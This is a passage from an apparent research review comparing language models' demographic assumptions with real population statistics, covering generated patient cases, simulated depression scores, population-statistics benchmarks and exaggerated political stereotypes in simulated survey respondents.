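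The models' scores probably have the same flaw as the counts, because a common group word can raise a sentence's score whatever the disease. Llama 3, which was trained on different text, is an extreme case. In English, all four versions ranked Asian people first for all 89 diseases, although Asian people had the lowest real rate for 11 of the 15 diseases with official figures. In French, they ranked Black people first for all 89. Because these rankings change with the language but not with the disease, they are weak evidence of what the models have learned about illness. Subtracting each group's average score across all diseases would remove much of this effect, just as the formula that Apsel and Jones used corrects for the separate frequencies of two words.

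The ten sentences also mix two different claims. "[disease] patients are usually [group]" is about the typical patient, while "[group] patients have a higher risk of developing [disease]" is about the rate. In the United States, diabetes patients are usually White, but Indigenous people have a higher risk of developing diabetes. The study averages the scores for both kinds of sentence and compares the average only with rates.

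These problems weaken the conclusion that the models had no grounding in real disease rates. Asking a model directly for population figures is a better test of whether it has learned those rates.

### Invented patients

When a language model writes practice cases for medical students, it can exaggerate how often a disease affects a particular ethnic group. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, had GPT-4 write 1,000 cases for each of 18 diagnoses. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that is more common in Black people, 97% of the patients were Black. The real share is about 38%, according to Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. Ahsan and colleagues also found that the post-trained version of the first OLMo made 69% of sarcoidosis patients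 Black and 74% of hepatitis B patients Asian, although the real share for hepatitis B is about 21%.

Always answering with the majority would not explain this, since neither group is a majority of the real patients. A likely reason is reporting bias, since medical writers mention a group when its risk is unusually high and seldom mention that many patients are White. A model can then treat the group with the highest rate as the group with the most patients. The odds that a sarcoidosis patient was Black were about 46 times as high in GPT-4's cases as among real patients. A student who inferred the risk from these cases would overestimate Black people's risk, relative to everyone else's, by the same factor.

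For some conditions, the models produced a sex difference that hardly exists in real patients. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* (2025), GPT-4 made 90% of its heart failure patients men, although men are about half of real patients. It overrepresented men in 14 of 15 heart and circulatory conditions. GPT-4o overrepresented men in 11 of the 15 and women in the other four.

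Ahsan and colleagues also found a link between these medical defaults and occupational ones. They took OLMo's internal numbers for the word "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer and inserted a strengthened copy while the model completed sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers. This changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences. The model apparently represents the sex of patients and workers in much the same way. Information about a patient's race was spread more widely through the model and was harder to change.

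Instructions do not reliably fix the proportions. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group, the results barely changed. When they told it to avoid bias, it replaced the original exaggeration with a different error, writing about too many women and Black patients for every disease.

Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, repeated the test with GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They told the models to follow the real racial distribution and avoid stereotypes, but none of the five matched it for any of the ten diseases. As with the invented workers, a model that writes one patient at a time cannot balance one patient against another.

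### Simulated depression scores

Depression questionnaires can show how severe models assume an illness is, as well as who they assume has it. Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, had four inexpensive models fill in the PHQ-8, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, as 120 kinds of people who differed in race, gender identity, income and relationship status. The models were told to answer according to the statistical likelihood of symptoms in each group. Each model answered 30 times for each kind of person under each of two descriptions, one written like a clinic's intake form and one in the first person, for 28,800 responses.

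The table compares the average scores with those in an American health survey from 2005 to 2018. It leaves out simulated transgender patients, for whom the survey has no comparable figures.

| Group | Survey | Models | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.91 | 7.15 | 4.24 |
| Black | 3.24 | 7.01 | 3.77 |
| Hispanic | 3.15 | 7.11 | 3.96 |
| Asian | 2.16 | 6.08 | 3.92 |
| Low income | 4.25 | 9.73 | 5.48 |
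| Middle income | 3.12 | 6.27 | 3.15 |
| High income | 2.23 | 4.98 | 2.75 |

The models overstated severity in every group, most of all for low-income patients. But the low-income comparison is not quite fair, because the prompt also said these patients were enrolled in Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Real low-income people on Medicaid average 5.52 on the questionnaire. Compared with that average, the overstatement falls to 4.21, about the same as for White patients.

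Part of the remaining excess may come from the survey. Interviewers asked the questions in person, which can make people less willing to admit to symptoms, and depression has become more common since then. People answered the 2021–2023 survey by computer. Using those newer figures shrinks each excess by roughly one point but eliminates none.

The models' depression scores showed stereotype exaggeration for income, but the racial gaps mostly vanished. The survey's gap between low and high incomes is 2.02 points, or 3.29 if the low-income group includes only people on Medicaid, while the models' gap was 4.75. Black people score 0.33 points higher than White people in the survey but 0.13 points lower in the simulations, a difference that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The survey's Hispanic–White gap of 0.24 points also disappeared. These results are averages across models,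 two of which gave Black patients higher scores than White patients and two of which gave them lower ones. Someone who used these simulated patients to study racial disparities in depression could wrongly conclude that there were none.

The individual patients were nevertheless plausible. Among responses with a score of at least 10, the usual threshold for moderate depression, 97.3% reported at least one of the two core symptoms, as a diagnosis requires. But too many of the patients were alike. In the survey, 77% of people scored 4 or below and about one in 170 scored 20 or more. The models put 55% of their patients between 5 and 9, and none of the 14,400 simulated patients in this comparison reached 20. One possible cause is that text about depression questionnaires mostly mentions people who have some depression.

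### When a patient's group helps a diagnosis

Base rates enter a diagnosis through Bayes' theorem:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is in people with the disease than in people without it. Suppose a symptom has a ratio of 10 in every group. At the survey rates, the probability of diabetes rises to 48% for a White patient with the symptom and 75% for an Indigenous patient, so the group makes a real difference. After a test with a ratio of 1,000, the probabilities are 98.9% and 99.7%, and the group hardly matters.

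Sex and pregnancy can change which diseases are possible. Zack and colleagues excluded lower abdominal pain from their diagnosis tests because its likely causes differ between women and men. The marking guide in *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical test, counts stereotyping as an error, but it also counts advice that is unsafe for the patient's age, sex or pregnancy status, so a model that ignored these facts would fail too.

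Zack and colleagues used 19 cases in which the correct diagnoses were supposed to be the same for everyone. In one, a sexually active teenager had a sore throat, and the most likely diagnosis was mononucleosis (glandular fever). GPT-4 ranked it first for every White patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the rest of these men, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. In a case of a blood clot in the lung, it ranked panic and anxiety higher for women than for men.

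GPT-4 did not consistently rank the correct disease higher in groups where that disease is more common, as it should have if it had been applying base rates properly. This weakens the argument that GPT-4 was just reflecting higher rates of sexually transmitted infections in some groups.

Xing and Gouliev repeated ten of the cases with newer models and found no significant racial differences for GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek V3, two for Gemini 2.5 Pro, four for Llama 3.3 and eight for Grok 3. They do not mention correcting for the number of tests, so a few of these differences could be due to chance. Tests of this design also cannot detect any benefit from group information, because the correct answer is the same for every group and using the information can only lower a model's score. A fairer test would include cases in which the correct ranking depends on the patient's group, and would check whether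 the model shifts its answer by the right amount.

### Treatment records and unstated groups

Records of treatment are a worse guide to what patients need than records of illness, because they also reflect doctors' decisions. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients receive less pain treatment than White patients. A model that learned this pattern from text and reproduced it would match past practice but be wrong about how much pain treatment a patient needs.

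Most current models do not appear to do this when asked directly. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models up to 56 pain cases, changing only the patient's race and sex or a name that suggested them. They ran some models with different settings and made 1,386 comparisons between the responses for a patient and those for a White man in the same case. None of the differences was significant after correction for the full number of tests. Six were significant after a weaker correction within each model, and in all six the Black patient received a higher pain rating or more offers of opioids.

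The result is most certain for pain ratings, where no difference in the 50 cases written by a clinician exceeded 0.17 points on a ten-point scale. The estimates for opioids are less precise and don't rule out modest differences. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The White man received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

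Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changed its answer when they repeated an identical prompt, and found that changing the patient's identity changed answers only slightly more often. Many earlier audits lack this baseline. For example, Purkayastha and colleagues found that adding a description of the patient's group changed 20.3% of answers to medical exam questions, but some of those answers might have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same.

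Models may be more prone to error when the question does not state a group. In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026), adding a sentence about equity to a medical question could make a model assume a race or social background the question had not mentioned. Across 47 models, a small share of these assumptions led to a wrong answer. The researchers' explanation is that text about equity often names particular groups, so mentioning equity makes those groups more likely to appear in the answer.

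Other details in a patient's notes can trigger similar associations. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) identifies a pattern of activity inside gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model, that appears when notes describe a patient as Black and also when they mention cocaine use or time in jail. In *Artificial Intolerance* (2026), stigmatising language in the notes shifted all nine models tested towards less intensive treatment. An audit that changes only the patient's stated race would miss this effect if doctors use such language more often about some groups than others.

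## Do models know population statistics? A test on ten national datasets

A model can learn some base rates from sentences that state them outright, such as "15% of engineers are women", rather than infer them from how often writers mention each group. Such a sentence is correct however rarely writers mention the people it counts. If a model learned enough official statistics and applied them, its default inferences could be accurate even though the rest of its training text was skewed.

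Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether models have learned population statistics. They built 169 tasks from ten large American datasets on work, education, health, medical spending, drug use, household finances, political views and arrests. In 75 tasks, a single condition defines each group, as in diabetes by state or sex by occupation. The other 94 combine two to five conditions, as in diabetes by age, sex and income, and always have a yes-or-no outcome.

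### Two ways to ask for a rate

One task concerns the share of people of each age who have ever used marijuana. In the first method, the prompt is "Has a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?", followed by "yes" and "no" as lettered answers. The researchers record the probability of each letter as the model's next token. In their illustration, "yes" has a probability of 0.01 and "no" has 0.03, so the implied share is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. Models tend to favour certain list positions, so the researchers also swap the answers and average the results.

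In the second method, the researchers ask the model for the percentage directly: "What is the probability that a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?" The model chooses from 22 answers, which are 0%, 100% and twenty ranges of five percentage points each. The researchers use the midpoint of the chosen range, so "0%–5%" counts as 2.5%.

Let P(x) be the share of the population in group x, P(y|x) the real share of that group with outcome y, and Q(y|x) the model's figure for the same share. The model's distance from reality is

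D(Q) = Σₓ P(x) Σᵧ |P(y|x) − Q(y|x)|,

which adds up the errors within each group and averages them over the population. The score is

100 × max(0, 1 − D(Q)/D₀),

where D₀ is the distance for a rule that requires almost no knowledge. One such rule splits every group evenly among the possible answers. For yes-or-no outcomes, another gives everyone the answer that is more common overall, and D₀ is the smaller of the two distances. A perfect match scores 100, and a model that does no better than these rules scores 0.

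The table gives the best average scores among the open models, whose internal numbers anyone can download.

| Method | One condition | Two to five conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the answers | 22 | 17 |
| Percentage chosen by the model | 41 | 33 |

The first method can give a low score to a model that has learned the rates perfectly. If fewer than half the people in every group have used marijuana, the best guess about each person is "no", as with Wagner and Abend's biased coin. But a model that puts all its probability on "no" matches the second rule exactly, so it scores 0.

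Post-training seems to push models towards this kind of certainty. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) tested whether models were calibrated on American census data. A model is calibrated if, for example, the cases it gives a 30% probability turn out to be true 30% of the time. Base models' multiple-choice probabilities were too close to even, while those of instruction-trained models were too extreme. Instruction training generally made the multiple-choice probabilities less calibrated but improved the percentages that models stated as numbers, so asking for a stated percentage is the fairer test of an assistant.

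A model can also rank people well despite giving overconfident probabilities. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), models inferred voters' racial group from their names. They ranked members of a group ahead of non-members at least as well as a standard method that relies on census tables. But GPT-4o's probabilities for voters in Florida had a calibration error of 0.16, compared with 0.10 for the standard method. A simple classifier trained on labels from a language model cut the error to 0.03. Even so, when the classifier's probabilities were used to estimate gaps between racial groups, the true gap fell within the estimate's margin of error for only five of twelve gaps in turnout and income, and for none of six gaps in party registration.

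### A rule that ignores the group

A rule that gives every group the overall average scores 46. Plečko and colleagues calculated this for 63 of the 94 tasks with several conditions. They gave the same 63 tasks to two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which did better than the open models. Even so, they conclude that every model they tested would score close to 0 if the scale were reset so that the overall-average rule scored 0.

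This comparison is more informative than the scores themselves because the original zero point is so easy to beat. A model can beat it by having learned that diabetes is uncommon but not extremely rare, even if it has learned nothing about who has it. A default inference is about a particular kind of person, so it is useful only if accounting for the person's group improves the estimate. In this test, a user would generally have done as well or better by using the correct national figure for every group.

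It doesn't follow that the models had learned nothing about groups. The rule has the correct overall average to start from, while a model has to supply both the average and the differences between groups. Suppose 12% of adults have a disease, made up of 4% of the younger half and 20% of the older half:

| Answers | Younger | Older | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0% | 0% | 12 points | 0 |
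| Correct difference, but 10 points too high | 14% | 30% | 10 points | 17 |
| Overall average for everyone | 12% | 12% | 8 points | 33 |
| Correct average, but half the difference | 8% | 16% | 4 points | 67 |

The model in the second row gets the gap between young and old exactly right, yet it scores half as much as a rule with no gap. The benchmark measures the accuracy of a model's proportions, not of its comparisons between groups, and Plečko and colleagues do not report the two kinds of error separately.

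The answer ranges cause a smaller problem. If a condition affects 1% of every group, the correct range is "0%–5%", which counts as 2.5%. That is further from the truth than 0%, so the correct answer scores nothing. But many of the tasks are about smoking, diabetes and home ownership, which are much more common than 1%, so the ranges cannot explain the overall result.

### Published tables and extra training

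Models did best on arrests, census questions, college degrees and occupations. For all but the census questions, the government publishes online the same breakdowns that the researchers asked about, and the models may have learned those tables. Plečko and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in two models by checking whether they scored higher when their answers were more certain, and found no such pattern. But that check is designed to detect memorised questions and answers, and a model could have learned a table without seeing the question.

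Stereotypes may also explain some of the models' success. The share of women varies so much between occupations that even a rough idea of which jobs are held mostly by men gives better estimates than guessing 50% for every job. For example, 15% of engineers are women, so a guess of 30% is off by 15 points, compared with 35 points for a guess of 50%.

The researchers also tested whether a model would learn the rates from text with the right proportions. They drew people from the national drug survey in proportion to the population and had another model, Gemma 3, write a short story about each one, including the person's age, sex, race, education and drug use. In the mention-rate formula, this means every kind of person was equally likely to be mentioned. They trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on 2,500 of these stories. When asked for percentages, Llama improved on 6 of 10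 tasks with one condition and Mistral on 3. On the 33 tasks with several conditions, both models scored 0 before and after training. Stories based on a health survey gave mixed results, and some scores fell.

An accurate sample of people did not produce accurate rates in this experiment, but the experiment was small. Dividing the stories among five age groups, two sexes, four racial groups and four levels of education would leave only about 16 stories for each combination. Pretraining uses far more text, and this experiment does not show what effect balanced text would have there.

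Post-training is not the main reason for the low scores. On the 94 tasks with several conditions, the instruction-trained version of each model did at least as well on average as its base version, though it did worse on some of them. Most models scored only slightly lower on tasks that mentioned sex or race than on other tasks, which could be because developers trained them to avoid generalising about such groups.

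### What a stated percentage is worth

A model might state one probability and act on another. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this on four medical tasks with GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the stated probability includes all the relevant information the model drew from the case, knowing the diagnosis too should not improve a prediction of whether the patient has the condition.

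Including the diagnosis reduced the prediction error for every model and task, but usually not by much. The average reduction was 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and 15% for Llama 4. For the stronger models, then, a stated percentage is a reasonable though imperfect guide to the estimate behind their decisions.

The models' percentages were often inconsistent with one another. If a group is half men and half women, and the rates are 10% for men and 20% for women, the overall rate has to be 15%. Yamin and colleagues asked for the overall figure and its components separately, and the models' answers typically strayed further from this rule than those of a simple statistical model trained on the real rates.

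*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measured how many real observations a model's estimates could replace. The researchers calculated 178 statistics from American health records, job advertisements and company data, many of them for unusual combinations of conditions that are unlikely to appear in any published text. Without access to the data or a search engine, the models gave estimates that could replace about five randomly chosen cases. A sample that small is imprecise, since when the true share is 30%, an estimate from five people has a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

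OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than five real cases did for 74% of the health statistics but only 37% of the pay statistics. Its estimates were more useful as a starting point, since combining them with five real cases beat using the cases alone about 70% of the time in all three subjects. The models' stated confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, so a user could not reliably use it to tell good estimates from bad ones.

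### Newer models and other countries

The models Plečko and colleagues tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and many are small. Newer models have learned many more official figures, at least for rich countries. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models the same 100 questions about population and health statistics in Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the three strongest models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6) answered 66% to 79% of the British and American questions correctly, but none of the three answered more than 29% of the Nigerian questions correctly. No model exceeded 31% on the Nigerian questions in any of the five languages tested.

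The same pattern appears in questions about 54 African countries, where Opus 5 was right 98% of the time on politics and 96% on culture, but only 26% on statistics. Afolabi and colleagues suggest this is because the figures, though public, are in the tables of PDF reports, while models learn mostly from ordinary prose. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

These questions are easier than the benchmark's because they ask for single published figures rather than rates for detailed combinations of conditions, but harder because an answer counts as correct only if it is nearly exact. A model that is two points off on every question would score close to zero, yet its default inferences would be quite good. Approximate estimates can be better than the NaijaFacts scores suggest. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026), Claude's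 estimates for 125 countries had a correlation of 0.77 with survey figures, with the smallest errors in Europe and the largest in Asia.

### Looking the figure up

Web search can supply figures a model has not learned, but it did not help GPT-4.1 when Plečko and colleagues gave it search for 11 tasks on which it had scored 0. It scored 0 again on all of them. Eight of the tasks were about marijuana use by combinations of traits, such as education and sex. A likely reason search didn't help is that few web pages report such detailed breakdowns.

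Search can fail even when the figure exists. Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial* quotes an explanation that the order in which a search algorithm ranks pages is slightly arbitrary. In one International Monetary Fund test of chatbots on official statistics, described in Conversable Economist's *statgpt the dangers of asking ai about statistics* (2026), testers entered the same request for the growth rates of seven leading economies ten times. The Fund's paper, *StatGPT* (Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues, 2026), concludes that chatbots frequently give "reasonable" but incorrect figures.

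The Fund's own system, also called StatGPT, uses the language model only to turn a question into a database query. The number comes from the statistical agency, so the model can't invent it, though it can still write the wrong query. The system works only for statistics that an agency has published. For more detailed groups, a model that can run code could download the survey records and calculate the rate itself. The benchmark's ten datasets are all public, but Plečko and colleagues did not test this approach.

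A model may only need to look up the overall average for its learned differences between groups to be useful. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 the national result for a survey question and asked how a particular group had answered. On 2,145 recent results, their answers were off by 3.7 to 3.9 percentage points on average, compared with 5.1 when the national result was used as the group's answer. On a separate set of opinion questions, they got the direction of group differences right about 79% to 83% of the time, with half credit when they left the national figure unchanged. Imam's company sells a competing model, so he had no incentive to overstate Claude's accuracy.

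Most of the 2,145 results came from questions that earlier surveys had also asked, so the models may have learned some of the group differences from those surveys. Still, the contrast with the earlier benchmark fits the worked example above, in which a model gets the differences right but the average wrong. Learned differences are not always this useful. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) scored simulated survey answers from 0 to 1 on whether they showed the right groups as alike or different. The median score across 164 combinations of model version, question and method was only about 0.06.

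Something also has to prompt the model to look up a statistic. A question about the share of women among engineers invites a search, but a request for a story about an engineer does not, even though the model has to choose the engineer's sex. Unless the user or developer has told the model to check such choices against official figures, it will use its default.

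## Political and survey stereotypes: real differences made larger

In Imam's test on European surveys, Claude usually judged the direction of group differences correctly, but a judgment can get the direction right and the size wrong. Political opinion is a good subject for measuring size because researchers have long surveyed people about both their own views and the views they believe each party holds.

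### Judging a group by what sets it apart

In *Stereotypes* (2016), Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues attribute exaggeration to memory. When people think about a group, they first recall the traits that distinguish it from another group, and then overestimate how common those traits are. Only about 10% of Irish people have red hair, but this is a higher share than in other populations, so people picture the Irish with red hair. Florida has a reputation as a state of old people, though only about 17% of Floridians are over 65 and ages there are much like those in the rest of the United States.

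In one experiment, 301 people looked for 15 seconds at 25 cartoon girls and 25 cartoon boys in T-shirts. Thirteen of the girls wore purple and twelve wore green. When the boys' shirts had the same mix of colours, 35% of participants named a group's less common colour as its most common. When the twelve boys in green wore blue instead, so that each group had a colour the other lacked, the figure rose to 46%.

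For opinions on a numerical scale, the theory leads to an approximate formula:

believed average = (1 + γ) × the group's true average − γ × the other group's true average,

where γ (gamma) is the degree of exaggeration and 0 means accuracy. Suppose Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3. If γ is 0.5, people will believe that Republicans average 6 (1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3) and Democrats 2 (1.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 5). The believed gap is always 1 + 2γ times the true one, so here it doubles from 2 to 4. If both groups have the same average, the formula gives the true value whatever γ is. People can exaggerate only a difference that exists, which psychologists call the "kernel of truth" in a stereotype.

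The theory works like the mention-rate formula, with ease of recall in place of the mention rate. In one version, people weight each trait by the ratio of its share in the group to its share in the comparison group, raised to some power. If the power is one half and the true shares are 20% and 10%, the weighting multiplies the trait's odds by 1.5 in the first group and divides them by 1.5 in the second, so people believe the shares are 27% and 7%. Writers who mention whatever distinguishes a group would put the same exaggeration into text, where a model could learn it.

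Bordalo and colleagues compared beliefs about American liberals and conservatives with those groups' actual opinions, using 45 moral questions and 66 results from political surveys. The believed gap was larger than the true one in 109 of the 111 comparisons, and the average excess was 0.62 points on scales of six or seven points. Beliefs about conservatives rose with conservatives' average and fell as liberals' average rose, as the formula predicts. The formula also requires the weight on conservatives' average to exceed 1 and the two weights to add up to 1, but the estimated weights were 0.96 and −0.58.

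### The dispute over whether stereotypes are accurate

Some psychologists think their field pays too much attention to such errors. In *Stereotype (In)Accuracy in Perceptions of Groups and Individuals*, Jussim, Crawford and Rubinstein (2015) call stereotype accuracy one of the largest and most replicable findings in social psychology. In *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, a blog post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Jussim counts more than 50 studies of demographic, national, political and other stereotypes. He ranks their results among the strongest in a field where fewer than 5% of effects exceed a correlation of 0.50. In *Unasked Questions*, Jussim (2018) accepts that not all stereotypes are accurate.

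According to Bordalo and colleagues, many studies have found that beliefs about race and gender are roughly accurate, while others have found that people exaggerate or understate the differences. The evidence of exaggeration is stronger for age and politics. They quote the psychologist David Schneider's conclusion that "some stereotypes held by some people for some groups are sometimes accurate".

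Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. A correlation shows whether people rank things correctly, and it doesn't change if they double every gap. In the moral questions, the true averages of the two groups explained 83% of the variation in beliefs about conservatives and 92% in beliefs about liberals. The beliefs followed reality closely, but they still exaggerated the gap by 0.66 points on average. Jussim's chapter *Pervasive Stereotype Accuracy* therefore also reviews discrepancy scores, which measure how far beliefs are from the truth.

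Researchers also disagree about what a stereotype claims. Many critics have called stereotypes inaccurate because they do not fit every member of a group. Jussim replies that a belief about a population has to be checked against the whole population, so individual exceptions do not refute it. The psychologists Bian and Cimpian object that many stereotypes may not be beliefs about proportions. They distinguish statistical beliefs from generic ones, which generalise without giving a number. Most people accept the generic statement "Mosquitoes carry malaria", although very few mosquitoes do, and no percentage would clearly confirm or refute it. Bian and Cimpian conclude that, whether stereotypes are statistical or generic, there is reason to doubt that people's social judgements are rational.

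A belief can also be right about a group's average but wrong about how much its members vary. Heterodox Academy, an association of academics, gives the example of someone who knows that the average man is 5 feet 9 inches tall but thinks 90% of men are within a thousandth of an inch of that height. It argues that everyday stereotypes are seldom about variation. But in a simulated population, variation matters as much as the average.

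The philosopher Beeghly argues in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?* that inaccuracy is not what makes stereotypes wrong. If she is right, proving a stereotype accurate would not settle whether anyone should use it.

### Models' beliefs about American parties

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, applied the kernel-of-truth formula to six models, all since superseded. They had each model place both parties 20 times on the scales for ten questions from a long-running American election survey, covering subjects such as abortion, defence spending and health insurance. Survey participants had also placed the parties and stated their own positions. The researchers used the average position of each party's supporters as the truth.

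The table gives the results for health insurance (1 is a government plan, 7 is private insurance) and the average gap between the parties over all ten questions.

| | Republicans | Democrats | Gap | Average gap, ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' own positions | 4.90 | 3.10 | 1.80 | 1.07 |
| People's placement of the parties | 5.13 | 2.88 | 2.25 | 1.52 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2.14 |
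| GPT-3.5 | 6.90 | 2.30 | 4.60 | 3.41 |

Jeoung and colleagues calculated γ from beliefs about Republicans. It averaged 0.44 for people, while the models' averages ranged from 0.59 (Llama 3 8B) to 1.66 (GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro). These averages are unstable because calculating γ involves dividing by the true gap between the two parties' supporters. On women's rights that gap was only 0.27 points, and people's γ for that question was 3.26. The median over the ten questions is 0.12 for people and 0.73 for GPT-4, so people placed Republicans fairly accurately on most questions, while GPT-4 usually placed them too far to the right. The models exaggerated less on a questionnaire about moral values, where their γ ranged from −0.33 to 0.90.

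Comparing the models with party supporters is not quite fair, because a party's leaders may hold stronger views than its voters. A model that places the party further from the centre could therefore be right. The same objection applies to Bordalo and colleagues, who used the same election survey. But their moral questions asked about a "typical" liberal or conservative, and people exaggerated those answers slightly more than the political ones. The election survey also goes back decades, and the American parties have since moved apart, so a model describing today's parties would seem to exaggerate. This second problem also affects the comparison between models and people.

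The exaggeration may well start in pretraining. In a small comparison, the base version of Llama 2 already placed the parties 1.64 points apart on average, compared with 2.14 after post-training.

Jeoung and colleagues also tried three instructions to reduce the exaggeration: warning the model about it, asking for reasons, and asking the model to revise its first answer after reading the warning. They measured the effect with κ (kappa). To calculate it, they took the answer that most distinguished Republicans from Democrats in a model's responses, divided its share for Republicans by its share for Democrats, and then divided the result by the share of real Republicans who gave that answer. On the political questions, asking for reasons lowered κ for all six models, for example from 115 to 33 for GPT-4. On the moral questions, asking the model to revise its answer worked best and lowered κ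 for five of the six.

These reductions may not be real. The researchers added one to every count to avoid dividing by zero, which makes κ depend on the number of answers collected. If a model gives an answer 20 times out of 20 for Republicans and never for Democrats, the ratio is 21 to 1. With only five repetitions, the ratio falls by a factor of 3.5, to 6 to 1. When GPT-4 had to give reasons, κ fell by almost exactly that factor on five of the ten political questions. This would happen if the researchers had repeated the new prompt only five times and GPT-4 still separated the parties as completely as before. Comparing the parties' average positions before and after each instruction would avoid the problem.

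### Simulated survey respondents

Some companies and researchers now use language models in place of survey participants, which requires a model to answer as one particular person. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models this way. They used 10 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers the United States, and 16 from the World Values Survey, with data from 63 countries. For about 100 real respondents per question, they gave the model a profile of each person, with details such as age, sex and education, and asked how that person would answer. The American profiles also included political views.

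They then measured how much of the variation in answers depends on a person's group:

η² = variation between group averages / total variation.

The share of variation explained by group ranges from 0, where knowing someone's group does not help predict their answer, to 1, where it determines the answer. One survey question was whether it is better for everyone if the man achieves outside the home and the woman takes care of the home and family. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's answers, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. On confidence in the people who run banks, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real people's answers and up to about 67% in the models'.

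These are the most extreme results. On the American survey, the median increase in η² was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt, and part of that increase is probably due to chance. The researchers calculated the real η² from thousands of people but the models' η² from about 100, and small samples inflate it. Dividing 100 people at random into seven political categories would give an η² of about 6% on average, even if politics had no effect on their answers, but chance cannot explain figures of 60% or more.

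Larger models were no more accurate in this respect, and Sonnet generally exaggerated more than Haiku. The models also added little information about individuals. A table of the most common answers among similar real people predicted individuals' answers at least as well as any model on the American survey, and 11 to 22 percentage points better on the world survey.

Part of the exaggeration comes from asking the model for its best guess, as with the invented workers. If 55% of conservatives and 45% of liberals agree with a statement, a model that always gives each group's more common answer raises the share of the variation explained by political views from 1% to 100%.

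That cannot explain the result for banks. The share of real people with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24% across the seven political categories. The most common answer was probably the same in every category, so always giving it would have removed the political difference. The models' answers apparently reflected an assumed political divide over banks that the survey does not show.

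Simulated votes can be accurate in total and still exaggerate the differences between groups. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude and Llama simulated the votes of real survey participants. Claude's error for the whole electorate never exceeded 3.1 percentage points, but its errors for large groups reached 10.8 points. In every election tested, both models produced too few Democratic votes among men and among people without education beyond high school. The most consistent errors exaggerated the real differences by gender and education.

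### Wider gaps and less variety

Many critics of simulated respondents have worried that models "flatten" groups, but the word has two meanings. Chen, Zhu and Zheng use it to mean reducing the differences between groups, and they present their result as the opposite. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, use it to mean losing variety within a group. A model can lose variety within groups while exaggerating the differences between them, and both errors raise η².

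For two groups of equal size, with averages a distance d apart and a standard deviation of s within each group,

η² = d² / (d² + 4s²).

| | Gap between groups (d) | Spread within groups (s) | Variation explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2 | 3 | 10% |
| Gap doubled | 4 | 3 | 31% |
| Spread halved | 2 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Both | 4 | 1.5 | 64% |

Doubling the gap has the same effect as halving the spread, and doing both is enough to turn the real 10% for gender roles into a figure like the models'.

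In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) measured the two errors separately, using three newer models and three American surveys. The table shows each model's result on one of the surveys as a multiple of the human value.

| Model | Gap between parties | Spread within parties | Variation explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
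| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

Qwen mostly widened the gap, while the other two models both widened it and lost much of the variety. GPT-6.1-Sol had the largest errors, but it answered all of a person's questions at once, while the other models answered them separately. This may have made each person's opinions more consistent with one another. In all three models, opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were more closely correlated than they are among real people.

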